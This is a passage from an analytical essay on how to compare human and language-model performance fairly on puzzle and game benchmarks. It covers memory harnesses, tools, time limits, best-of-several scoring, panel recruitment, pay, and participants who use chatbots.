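The human figures come from four volunteers, all with a master's degree or doctorate in computer science. The percentages suggest that they tried only seven to nine puzzles per game and level, while the models tried 1,000. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, but the difference on hard grids is very large. People may have reasoned better, or they may have found it easier to see which characters were above and below each other. These results don't separate the two explanations, and o3-mini is now an old model.

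Feedback can also be wrong. In *What to Ask Next?*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested models on Turtle Soup puzzles, in which a player hears the strange ending of a story and asks yes-or-no questions to find out what happened. Each model asked the questions and also answered them, in a separate role with access to the solution. A weak model therefore got less reliable answers.

In one puzzle, a man had promised to bring help to colleagues stranded in the desert, but he failed and they died. The questioner asked whether the broken promise had directly harmed the person it was made to, and the model answering the questions wrongly said no. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that such errors can mislead the questioner. A model's score therefore depends on how well it answers as well as how well it asks, and a person questioning a competent host would have an easier game than a model whose host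 makes these errors.

The answering model also marked answers that touched on an important clue. When Zhou and colleagues removed the marker in a test with the model DeepSeek-R1, the average score fell from 57.1 to 46.7. A fair comparison has to give such hints to both people and models, or to neither.

### The scoring program

A program can check a sudoku answer the same way whether a person or a model wrote it. Turtle Soup answers are harder to grade because they are stories in the player's own words. Zhou and colleagues had four experienced players attempt all 400 Chinese puzzles, and scored their final summaries with the same automatic grader they used for the models' summaries.

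DeepSeek-R1 grades the summary. It breaks the true story into two to five points about the logic and three to eight details, checks the summary for each of them, and also compares the summary with the whole story. The logic and the details each count for 30% of the score, and the overall match counts for 40%.

People averaged between 67.9 and 75.1, depending on the type of story. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored about 13 points below the human average. Using the same grader for both rules out a human judge being kinder to people, but the grading can still suit one side better. The models' software prepared separate notes on logic, details and conclusion, which are the categories the grader checks. A person who understood the whole story might leave out a detail as too obvious and lose points for it. The grader, DeepSeek-R1, was also one of the models tested, so it graded its own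 summaries. Researchers could check whether any of this affected the scores by asking people to grade a sample of summaries without knowing who wrote them.

The clembench comparison uses fixed scoring formulas. In Taboo, a pair gets 100 points if the partner guesses the word from the first clue, 50 from the second and 33 from the third. When Beyer and colleagues played the games, they scored 80.5 in Taboo, 72 in a word-guessing game like Wordle, 95.2 in a game where one player describes a grid for the other to draw, and 100 in a picture-identification game, for an average of 86.93. In 2025, Schlangen and colleagues reported that the best model on the same games, o3-mini, had reached 82.23.

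The rules and scoring were the same for the humans and o3-mini, but the items probably weren't, because each version of clembench has its own set of words and pictures and o3-mini's score comes from a later version than the human score. Schlangen and colleagues also call the 86.93 "average human performance", but it is an average over games played by the experts of the 2024 study. These experts led o3-mini by less than five points, which is little evidence of whether a typical newcomer would have beaten it.

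A shared scoring program doesn't make results comparable if researchers then select them differently. *AppSci-Bench* used the same evaluation for business-task agents built by people and by Claude Opus 4.8. However, it counted each human attempt separately, while the model's result was the mean of three successful attempts. If the model also failed on some attempts, that mean somewhat overstates its performance. Even so, neither side was consistently ahead, and the better of the two people beat the model on most tasks.

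### Asking people to do what a language model does

Most of these designs adapt a human task for models. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) instead had people predict the next token of a text, the task language models are trained on.

In the first experiment, 60 people worked through random passages from the web, guessing each next token and then seeing the right answer. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time, and even GPT-Neo-125M, a tiny model, did better than every participant. Seven people each made more than 500 guesses, which took around five hours, and their accuracy was close to the group average.

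Guessing the single likeliest token leaves out much of what a model does, since a model gives a probability to every possible token. The standard measure for this is perplexity. If $p_i$ is the probability that a predictor gave to the token that actually came next at step $i$, then over $N$ steps

$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{L}, \qquad L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 p_i .$$

A predictor that gave the right token a probability of 1/4 in one case and 1/16 in another has $L = (2+4)/2 = 3$ and a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 8 is equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time.

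Nobody can write down probabilities for all of the roughly 50,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary, so in the second experiment 54 people saw a passage and two possible next tokens, and said how likely it was that the first was the right one. Such comparisons can be used to calculate a person's probability for the right token. Suppose there were only three possible tokens, the right one was "cat", and a person thought "dog" was half as likely as "cat" and "car" a quarter as likely. The person's probability for "cat" would be 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or about 57%. To avoid asking about all 50,000 tokens, Shlegeris and colleagues used the small model GPT-2 to generate plausible alternatives and corrected for how often it generated each one. People again did worse than small language models.

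People had the same text as the models and had to answer in the same units, but they were at a disadvantage because they didn't know how the text was divided into tokens. A sensible guess could be wrong because the token ended in the middle of a word. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, about 62% of the total, the gap between people and models shrank considerably. This may be partly because the restriction also removed many rare names, which models know better than people do. The website had no way to enter invisible tokens such as line breaks, so the researchers excluded these cases, which made up 6.3% of the questions.

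In the second experiment, people could choose only among 11 probabilities between 1% and 99%, and some found the scoring system hard to understand. A person with good intuitions about language but little practice in expressing confidence as a percentage would get a poor perplexity. Shlegeris and colleagues checked the effect of the limited choices by rounding the models' answers to the same 11 values. They also estimated the models' perplexity with the same indirect method they used for people, which is fairer than comparing an estimate for people with an exact value for models. They accept that poor calibration probably explains part of the high human perplexity.

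The gap in the first experiment was so wide that it is still strong evidence that people are worse than large language models at this exact task. The comparison with the smallest models is less certain. Neither experiment shows that those models were better with language in general. People wrote more coherent text than GPT-2, and writing well requires only one good continuation, while this test also rewards accurate estimates of how likely all the others are.

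## Matching memory, tools, time and attempts

A person and a model that see the same screen and choose from the same actions may still differ in how much of the game they remember, what tools they can use to work things out, how long they have, and how many attempts they get.

Someone who plays a game for ten minutes remembers roughly what happened and why they made their moves, but a model has only the record its harness passes on. The people who build the harness therefore have to decide how much to include.

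### One model with two kinds of memory

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. The benchmark requires a player to work out the rules from the effects of each action and apply them in later levels, so forgetting hurts performance.

With the standard harness, the model keeps only its own notes from one move to the next. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses compaction and keeps the hidden reasoning the model produces before it replies. The best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

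Those two scores come from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it replies. The full results, with costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars, are:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
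| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

At the same effort setting, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 points at max to about 80 at low. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run instead of averaging several, so chance may explain the small differences among the Provider Adapter scores, but it does not explain a gap of 36 points or more at every setting.

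More thinking helped a lot with the standard harness and hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. This would make sense if a model without its earlier reasoning has to work out much of the game again on every move. The score of 35.2% with no reasoning effort doesn't fit the pattern, since it is twice the score at low effort, and ARC Prize doesn't explain it. If that setting really switches hidden reasoning off, there was little reasoning to preserve, so most of the 61-point gain in the bottom row must have come from keeping a fuller record of the game.

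The better memory also reduced run time and token use. ARC Prize compared the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that the model solved with both harnesses. The Provider Adapter runs were about 3.7 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens.

OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A board has 64 by 64 cells, so the record could hold at most 42 boards, even at one character per cell. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, the score on the public games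 rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

### Which memory is more like a person's?

ARC Prize's human testers had no scratch pad. They remembered the game and what they had been trying to do, without having to decide in advance which parts to remember. The Provider Adapter is closer to this kind of memory than the standard harness, under which a model is more like a person who forgets everything after each move except what they wrote in a notebook.

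GPT-6 Astra kept good notes in a shorthand it invented. For example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" recorded planned changes to two coloured mechanisms. But the human testers never had to keep such notes, so the 62.7% result is weak evidence of how the model compares with them.

The Provider Adapter isn't an exact match either. A model can reread the precise coordinates of any object still in its record, whereas a person usually remembers only roughly where things were a few minutes ago. Compaction also loses information. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of the model, OpenAI acknowledges that a summary can leave out why an earlier fix failed. A person who had spent an hour on that fix would probably remember.

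The standard harness is more useful for comparing models with each other, because they all get the same minimal interface. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, clearly labeled. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should solve the games with the standard harness. That is a reasonable requirement for a machine, but a stricter test than the human participants took.

Labels are important because the two conditions are easy to mix up. In its announcement, OpenAI lists 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and mentions the different harness in a footnote. The 7.8% comes from the official harness, so its closest match is GPT-6 Astra's 62.7%, which is still a gain of 54.9 percentage points. Willison (2026) gave both of the new model's scores in *GPT-6 Astra* on the day of its release.

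Some harnesses give a model a better memory than any person has. *VISTA* describes the results of adding features one by one for GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games.

| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness, with boards as grids of numbers | 13.3 |
| Pictures instead of number grids | 47.3 |
| Higher limits on actions and time | 51.7 |
| One continuous conversation with compaction | 65.8 |
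| Two files for notes | 70.1 |
| Exact copies of all earlier screens, which the model can call up and enlarge | 94.1 |
| Exact colour values of chosen pixels | 99.0 |

How much each addition helps depends on the order in which they are made. Pictures added 34 points at the start, but the finished harness did about as well with number grids as with pictures. Good memory may make up for a format that is hard to read, or the pictures may have helped at first partly because they take up less of the model's limited memory.

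The stored screens made a large difference, and no human tester had a comparable record. With the finished harness, Claude Opus 5 used 57.4% fewer actions than first-time players. Some of that lead may come from perfect records rather than quicker understanding. A designer could test this by letting a few people scroll back through their own games.

### Tools that do part of the thinking

ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra with a third harness, PRO-LONG, which lets the model write and run its own code. For each game, the model wrote programs to read the board, simulate the rules and search for solutions. In a maze game with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and one for moving patrols. It used another to check its predictions against what happened.

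A program with its own copy of the game can try thousands of moves there without any of them counting as actions. This is a large advantage in a benchmark that scores players by how few actions they take. People can also plan ahead in their heads without using actions, but they can't try thousands of moves that way.

ARC Prize keeps the PRO-LONG results separate from its human comparison because the human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad. It describes these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. In its official tests, models have no extra tools by default, and people get the same game actions as models, through buttons and keys.

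### Ten minutes or a hundred steps

ARC-AGI-3 is turn-based, so nothing moves while a player thinks, and slow thinking is less of a problem for both people and models. People still have limited session time, and they attempted about nine games in 90 minutes.

Time matters much more in games that keep moving. *Game2Player* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested people and models on 287 tasks from 50 web games, including platformers, shooters and racing games. Fifteen people made 302 attempts, so most tasks had only one human player. The players read the same instructions as the models, played in real time with a keyboard and mouse, and had up to ten minutes per attempt. Models had at most 100 steps, and the game paused at each step while they decided what to do.

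| | Average progress towards the goal | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 69.4% | 51.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low effort | 62.7% | 39.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort | 62.0% | 41.1% |

The pauses favour the models, which can study a frozen screen, whereas a person has a fraction of a second to avoid an obstacle. In the recordings that Jiang and colleagues used to estimate costs, GPT-6.1 Sol took 7.6 hours of real time for every hour of gameplay. Without the pauses, the model would have lost many of the faster games before making its first move.

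The limit of 100 steps probably favours people, who can press 1,200 keys in ten minutes at two keys a second. A model can combine several timed key presses in one step, so the difference is smaller than these numbers suggest, but it may still run out of steps on long tasks. The model attempts that Jiang and colleagues kept as training data, most of them by Claude Haiku 5.5, had a median length of 99 steps. The median human attempt took about one minute on easy tasks and six minutes on very hard ones, well under the time limit.

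These two mismatches bias the comparison in opposite directions, so it is hard to know whether people's lead of about seven points in progress is too large or too small. Jiang and colleagues treat the human scores as a reference for first-time play, not an upper bound, and point out that their model scores don't measure play in real time. Giving some people a pause button and some models 400 steps would show how much each limit matters.

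Memory seems to matter less in these shorter attempts than in ARC-AGI-3. Jiang and colleagues normally gave models such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash their notes and actions from all earlier steps, but not their private reasoning. When they cut this history to the last six steps, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's progress rose from 39.5% to 42.4%, while Qwen3.8-Flash's fell from 45.1% to 38.9%. A memory limit that greatly lowers a model's score in one benchmark may therefore have a small or mixed effect in another.

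Hickey, Knight and Bishop (2026), in *Can Language Models Play the Wikipedia Game?*, also gave people ten minutes and models 100 steps. In this game, a player starts at one Wikipedia article and tries to reach another by following links. Nine people played 109 games. A website timed them and counted their steps, but they reported their own successes. Hickey and colleagues say the conditions weren't strict.

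The best models, which included GPT-4o and o3-mini, reached the target about as often as people, but people needed fewer steps in the games they won. These models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

A person who spends 20 seconds on each article can visit only 30 articles within the ten-minute limit, while a model can visit 100. In the games GPT-4o won, it took an average of 21.6 more steps than the shortest route, so a limit of 30 steps would have turned many of its wins into losses. The time limit therefore lowers people's success rate compared with the models'. It also makes people look more efficient, because it removes long games from the human wins.

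Other differences complicate the comparison. Self-reporting would raise the human success rate if people were less likely to report failures. People could read the articles, while a model saw only the titles of the links and a summary of the target. But a model that named a link that wasn't there could try again up to four times without using a step.

Hickey and colleagues checked whether the time limit could explain why people's routes looked so different. They modelled the number of extra steps, $x$, beyond the shortest route as

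$$\Pr(x) = \binom{x+n-1}{x}(1-p)^x p^n .$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps a player has to get right, and $p$ is the chance of getting a step right on each try. For the models, $n$ was close to 1, as if most of the difficulty lay in finding a single crucial link. For people, it was around 3. The clock was most likely to cut short human games with more than ten extra steps. When Hickey and colleagues treated those games as unknown, the estimate of $n$ for people was 4.45, with an uncertainty of 2.15. Setting $n$ to 1 fitted the human games much worse. People seem to search differently from these models, even if the clock makes people look more efficient than they are.

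Comparing costs instead of minutes or steps leaves a similar problem, because the result depends heavily on what counts as a cost. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, while by its figures the energy their brains used would have cost about 0.067 cents as electricity. The first figure is around 19,000 times the second.

### First try, best try or practised try

A first-try score counts only a player's first attempt. A best-of-several score counts only the best attempt. A practised score counts only later attempts, after the player has had a chance to learn from the early ones.

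ARC Prize uses first attempts because, according to its *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings*, a player's first run shows how efficiently they learn, while later runs also reflect what they have memorised. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that each participant saw a game only once and had a single attempt to beat it. This rule is harder to enforce online. In the preview, some people may have played anonymously before logging in, so ARC Prize didn't use those results for its standard scores.

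A single attempt can still include retries. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports that a reset in ARC-AGI-3 restarts the current level but counts as an action, so starting again after a mistake lowers the player's score. Jiang and colleagues similarly allow another try after a loss if the game permits it, but a person has only the rest of the ten minutes and a model only the rest of its 100 steps.

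Counting the best of several tries can raise a score a great deal. Suppose a player has a 50% chance of success on each independent try. Both of two tries fail in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases, so the player succeeds at least once in 75%. In general, with a chance $p$ per try and $k$ tries, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k .$$

| Chance per try | One try | Best of two | Best of four |
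|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 36% | 59% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 94% |
| 80% | 80% | 96% | 99.8% |

If a person with a 50% chance of solving a problem gets one try and an equally good model gets two, the model will appear 25 points better.

Real gains are often smaller, because some tasks are easy for a model and others are almost impossible. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on a single try and 68.7% within four tries. If every try at every task had the same independent 55.9% chance of success, the formula would give 96% within four tries. Researchers therefore can't use the formula to convert a published best-of-four score into a first-try score, and need the results of the individual tries instead.

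A person's second try isn't independent of the first. *ARC-AGI-1*, an earlier benchmark in the ARC-AGI series, consists of coloured-grid puzzles. In *H-ARC* (2024), a study of how well people solve them, participants had three attempts per puzzle and learned after each one whether it was correct. With this feedback, a person who has narrowed a puzzle down to two possible rules, one of them correct, will solve it within two tries 100% of the time. A model that starts afresh each time and picks between the same two rules at random will do so 75% of the time. Matching the human condition requires giving the model its first answer and the feedback that it was wrong.

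The best-of-two rule can favour the side whose scores vary more, even when both sides follow it. If scores follow a bell curve, the better of two independent scores is on average about 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. The rule therefore adds about 2.3 points for a player whose scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, but about 0.6 points for a player whose standard deviation is 1 point.

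The effect of practice is harder to measure. The human score for GameWorld, another set of browser games, comes from one expert who had studied the rules and practised the controls. The expert averaged 82.6% progress and completed 77.1% of the tasks. On the games in Jiang and colleagues' study, first-time players averaged 13 points less progress, and their completion rate was 25 points lower. Jiang and colleagues suggest that their games are harder, and the models' results support this, since models also made 13 points less progress on them. But the models' completion rate was only about 8 points lower. The expert's practice may therefore explain part of the larger gap in people's completion rates, although one expert is too few to be sure.

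Models can practise too. Jiang and colleagues also had coding agents write programs that play the games, watch the results and revise the code. In the racing game *Offroaders 2*, the finished program averaged 100% progress, compared with 19.7% for the best of four models that played from screenshots. The program also had direct access to information such as the positions of visible objects, so practice isn't the only reason for the gap. It would make no sense to compare such a program with someone who has just opened the game. Training data can also give a model practice, which is harder to detect. *VISTA* used public games that came out before its models, and its researchers can't rule out that the models had seen them.

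### Choosing what to match

Identical limits make it easier to tell where a difference in scores comes from and prevent a designer's cleverness from being credited to the model. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that, with a harness built by hand for one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game but 0% on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize therefore aims to use the same procedure for everyone, so that no person or model has extra information or strategic help.

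The same limit can restrict one side much more than the other. A rule that players may keep only their notes between moves restricts only the model, because nobody can make a person forget the game after each move. A ten-minute limit restricts a person who is reading articles much more than a model that picks a link in a second.

The alternative is to let each side work as it normally does. OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings its products use. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts this within limits. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he allows general settings available to every customer, but not harnesses made for the benchmark. He admits that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but finds this acceptable if the settings and costs are clear.

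A model's normal means also change quickly. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it was already introducing a version of its coding software that lets the model search its earlier work instead of relying on a summary. A score obtained with normal means therefore needs a date and a description of the harness.

Which conditions to match depends on the claim. To show that a model can learn a new game in as few moves as a person, both need the same information and must be on their first try, but each should keep its own ordinary memory. GPT-6 Astra's results with the Provider Adapter are good evidence for such a claim about ARC-AGI-3, since at max effort it used on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human reference. A claim about quick reactions requires the clock to run for both sides, so Jiang and colleagues' scores can't support one.

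A test of whether a model can do someone's job should give both the model and the person the resources they would normally have. The model may run code, but the person should also have a computer, reference works and enough time. ARC Prize's human testers had no paper and no code, so they don't provide a baseline for GPT-6 Astra's results with PRO-LONG. A few programmers could provide one if they played the same unfamiliar games with laptops available.

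## Recruiting, instructing and paying a small panel

After deciding what participants may see and use, most designers start by recruiting whoever is nearby, and this choice itself affects the panel's score.

### Where the people come from

Colleagues and friends are the easiest people to recruit. They answer messages, put up with a clumsy website and have little reason to cheat. Epoch AI found its board-game players this way. But the friends of AI researchers are probably better educated and fonder of puzzles than most people, which raises the human score. They may also not try very hard if they are taking part as a favour, which lowers it.

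Students have similar advantages and often more free time. Computer science students, a common choice, are also used to formal rules, keyboards and games, so they are likely to do better than most adults on the kinds of tasks that benchmark designers favor.

Platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), where people do short tasks for money, can supply strangers of many ages and occupations, but researchers usually filter them. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) describes a panel of US-born Americans aged 18 to 70 who grew up speaking only English, had finished high school, and reported no dyslexia, autism or attention disorder. They had also completed at least 100 earlier tasks on Prolific with no rejections. Such filters can make sense in a study of language, but they produce a panel of experienced and unusually reliable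 test-takers, whose average score may be well above the general public's.

Researchers can also test members of the public in person, as ARC Prize did for its games. Staff can then see whether participants understand the controls and whether they are using a phone. But rooms and staff cost money, and only people who live nearby and have a free hour or two can take part.

### Why panels stay small

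The main obstacle is the number of hours each person has to spend. Epoch AI allowed up to 60 hours per participant, or 900 hours for 15 people. In *AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 106 people each played ten games for two minutes each. The entire panel played for about 35 hours, less than Epoch allowed a single participant.

Designers with a fixed budget have to choose between many people who play briefly and a few who play for a long time. A brief test can't measure what people learn over a week, while a long one excludes most people with full-time jobs or small children. Fatigue also limits how many items one person can attempt, so human baselines often cover only part of a benchmark. The human study in *CREATE* (2026), a benchmark of visual association puzzles, used 80 of the 155 puzzles and five participants, who had three attempts at each puzzle.

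Of the 80 puzzles, 56 were solved by at least one of the five participants and 39 by at least one of the eleven models. Nine of the 39 puzzles that models solved were not solved by any participant. These nine may not be hard for people in general, because a sixth participant might have solved several of them.

Sometimes an analysis uses only one person from the panel. *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, compares the mistakes of three models with those of the best performer among those who took the full test. One person's mistakes are useful examples of how people go wrong, but they can't show which mistakes are typical.

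### Seventeen friends and a word game

A study of the *New York Times* puzzle Connections shows how much can depend on such choices. Players sort 16 words into four groups of four, and many words seem to fit several groups. In one puzzle, "followers", "likes" and "shares" look like a group about social media, but each belongs to a different group. "Followers" goes with "sheep", "lemmings" and "puppets" as words for conformists.

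In *Connecting the Dots*, Samadarshi, Mustafa and colleagues (2024) tested five models on 438 Connections puzzles. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completely solved 18% of them. For comparison, the researchers then recruited 12 novices with little or no experience of the game and five regular players. All 17 were unpaid peers of the researchers, aged 14 to 60.

Samadarshi and colleagues considered the puzzles mentally tiring, so each novice played only about 8 to 12, for a total of 100. The regular players did ten each. In the study, people and models had to submit all four groups at once, with a single try, whereas the newspaper's version lets players submit one group at a time and make a few mistakes. The table shows how many groups the people and models got right.

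| Correct groups | Novices, 100 games | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, same games | Regular players, 50 games | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, same games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 17 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 39 | 41 | 7 | 20 |
| 2 | 13 | 27 | 9 | 13 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 (solved) | 18 | 12 | 32 | 10 |
| Average | 1.37 | 1.52 | 3.06 | 1.78 |

Novices solved 18 games and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 12, so Samadarshi and colleagues conclude that the novices did slightly better. But the model found more groups on average and was less likely to find none. The results are close enough that the ranking depends on which measure is used.

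Part of the difference in solved games comes from the website. People assigned each word to a group with a drop-down menu, so anyone who got three groups right automatically got the fourth. The model wrote its answer as text and sometimes repeated or omitted a word, so it could get exactly three groups right. If the website had completed the fourth group for the model too, it would have solved 15 of the novices' games instead of 12.

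The regular players' lead is much too large for this to explain. They solved 64% of their games, compared with 20% for the model. But the puzzles had all appeared in the newspaper between June 2023 and August 2024, so regular players may have solved some before. Samadarshi and colleagues don't mention checking for this. The model may have had a similar advantage, since websites publish the answers and some of those answers could have been in its training data.

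The panel also can't show how well regular players do in general. The five were acquaintances of the researchers, who acknowledge that this may have biased the sample. The published results combine everyone's games, so a reader can't tell whether the novices were about equally good or whether two or three people solved most of the 18 games.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024. Reasoning models released since then solve most Connections puzzles, so its scores are now only of historical interest.

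### Two students or a hundred strangers

*GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 34 browser games with 170 tasks, used an even smaller panel, made up of two postgraduate computer science students. One had no previous exposure to the games or tasks, and the other, the expert, had practised beforehand. Each could make at most 100 key presses or mouse clicks per task, to match the models' limit of 100 actions.

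| | Tasks completed | Average progress towards the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Student without previous exposure | 55.3% | 64.1% |
| Student who had practised | 77.1% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, the best model at the time | 21.2% | 41.9% |

The practised student completed 37 more tasks than the other. The difference may be due to practice, talent or experience with other games. Ouyang and colleagues could have separated the effect of practice from the other two by letting the other student practise and then play again. They did repeat the test ten times for some models, and the share of tasks the same model completed typically varied by only about one percentage point, compared with the 22 points between the two students.

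The student without previous exposure may have been new only to these browser versions, since the games include such well-known titles as Tetris, Pac-Man, Minesweeper and Wordle. The games also have five tasks each on average, so this student had usually had some practice at a game by its last task.

AI GameStore has a much broader panel. Its 100 games are simplified versions of popular phone and computer games. Ying and colleagues recruited 106 people on Prolific, with an average age of 39, and assigned each of them ten games at random. Each game therefore had ten or eleven players, and nobody played the same game twice.

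In each game, the score of the median participant counts as 100. A model that gets half as many points as this person therefore scores 50. The best model had an overall score of only 8.5, but this doesn't mean that it got about a twelfth of the human score in every game. Ying and colleagues used the geometric mean, which very low scores pull down a lot, and counted any score below 1 as 1. If a model matched the median participant in half the games and got nowhere in the rest, its overall score would be

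$$\sqrt{100 \times 1} = 10 .$$

The models did in fact make almost no progress in 30 to 40% of the games.

The large panel gives a better idea of how newcomers perform, but only in their first two minutes. Someone who needs 20 seconds to find the right keys loses a sixth of the available time. The game paused every second for the models, so they had no time limit for reasoning about the controls.

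*VISTA* reports that a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, beat the novice score on GameWorld and the human median on ten of the AI GameStore games when run with the paper's visual harness. The GameWorld result means that the model did better than one particular student, whereas the AI GameStore result means that, on those ten games, it did better than the middle of a fairly diverse group of adults who had just started to play.

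### What people read before they start

In the Connections study, the model's prompt was far longer than the instructions for people. It contained the rules, three solved puzzles, and tips, for example that the hardest group often consists of compound words that share a first or last part. Samadarshi and colleagues had tested an earlier version on 30 puzzles and added advice to prevent the mistakes they saw. People got one screen with two examples of groups, a reminder that they had only one try, and a warning about words that seem to fit several groups.

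The researchers shortened the text to avoid overwhelming people, which is reasonable because many participants would only skim a long page. But the shorter text left novices to discover common tricks that the model's prompt included. Regular players had probably learned most of these tricks already, so they were at less of a disadvantage. A designer who wants to compare a model with novices could remove the tips from the prompt, or present them to people as a short tutorial with one solved puzzle at a time.

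If people fail because they don't understand the buttons, their scores are a poor measure of how well they can solve the puzzles. A practice round with the same buttons but a different puzzle teaches the controls without giving away the strategy. It uses up some of a participant's time and patience, though, which matters if the session lasts only 20 minutes.

Researchers can also ask panel members a few questions about the rules before the test begins. Excluding everyone who makes a mistake raises the baseline, because it removes careless readers and perhaps some people who would have found the task hard. Showing the instructions again and letting people retry keeps more of the original panel. Models rarely get this kind of help, and one that misunderstands the prompt usually gets a low score.

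Instructions should also say whether to guess. In *The Shared Word*, the person sometimes left a line empty because no answer seemed good enough. The models left a question unanswered only when they ran out of room to reason or write. If wrong answers aren't penalized, a person who leaves blanks will score lower than an equally good person who always guesses. A sentence such as "please answer every question, even if you are unsure" would fix this.

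People may also behave differently if they know that researchers will compare them with AI. Some will try harder, while others may find it silly to defend humanity against a machine. The Connections website at least hinted at the comparison by welcoming players to a "Connections Game for Smart Humans", and it had a leaderboard with everyone's scores. Epoch AI made the comparison explicit by labelling its lower bonus "better than AI". Neither study had a group that didn't know about the comparison, so the effect on the scores is unknown. It is probably small compared with the effects of experience and time, but it would be cheap to test.

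### Pay and missing participants

Unpaid volunteers can be very motivated, especially if they enjoy the task and can see their names on a leaderboard. But researchers can hardly ask them for 60 hours of work, and volunteers who lose interest have no reason to continue.

A flat payment per task rewards speed. Suppose a task pays $10 and takes half an hour if done carefully. A participant who rushes through it in 15 minutes earns $40 an hour instead of $20, as long as the researchers accept the work. Hourly pay removes this incentive, but it gives people no financial reason to do well and may reward them for being slow.

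Paying for results encourages effort, but it also makes cheating more profitable. A bonus for reaching a certain score doesn't motivate people who are sure they will reach it or have given up on it. In Epoch AI's study, the bonus increased at 10 and 15 objectives, so a participant who expected to finish with about 12 had no financial reason to aim for 13. Paying a small amount for each additional objective would have avoided this, although it might have discouraged people from taking risks for a very high score.

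How researchers handle excluded participants can matter as much as the pay. Even with its strict filters, the study of English speakers excluded 16 of 56 people (29%) in the first experiment and 22 of 62 (35%) in the second, leaving 40 in each. Some exclusions are necessary, such as people who don't belong to the intended population. But if researchers exclude people for being inattentive, the baseline measures how well attentive people do, and it shouldn't be used to predict how an ordinary worker would perform when bored.

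The simplest safeguard is to set the exclusion rules before seeing any scores and to publish the average both with and without the excluded participants. Researchers can also report how well participants who left early were doing when they stopped.

### When participants use AI themselves

Online participants can paste a question into a chatbot and copy the answer. If some do, the human baseline partly measures the models it is meant to be compared with.

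*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) gives recent figures for how common this is. Researchers ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and MTurk, using participants from the United States with approval ratings above 98%. Their detection methods flagged 8% of the 50 Prolific participants and 83.7% of the 49 MTurk participants. About 41% of the MTurk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together or were the same person. None of the Prolific participants did.

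These numbers are estimates, and the 8% represents only four people, so the true rate for this survey on Prolific could easily be 3% or 15%. Detection methods also miss some people who used AI and flag some who didn't. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) notes that automated classifiers, behavioural signs and participants' own reports give different estimates. Some people use AI only to translate the instructions or improve their English, which may do little harm to a baseline for puzzles but could ruin one for writing. No plausible detection error would make the two platforms' rates similar.

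Cheating can change a human baseline substantially. Suppose people would average 50% on a test without help, a model scores 90%, and participants who cheat copy all its answers. The human average rises to 53.2% if 8% of the panel cheats and to 83.5% if 83.7% cheats, which shrinks the gap between people and the model from 40 points to less than 7. On a task where people are better than models, cheating would lower the human score, so in both cases it tends to make people and models look more alike than they are.

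The best-human score is even more vulnerable, because a single cheat is enough to spoil it. If each participant has an 8% chance of cheating, the chance that a panel of 30 contains at least one cheat is

$$1 - 0.92^{30} \approx 92\% .$$

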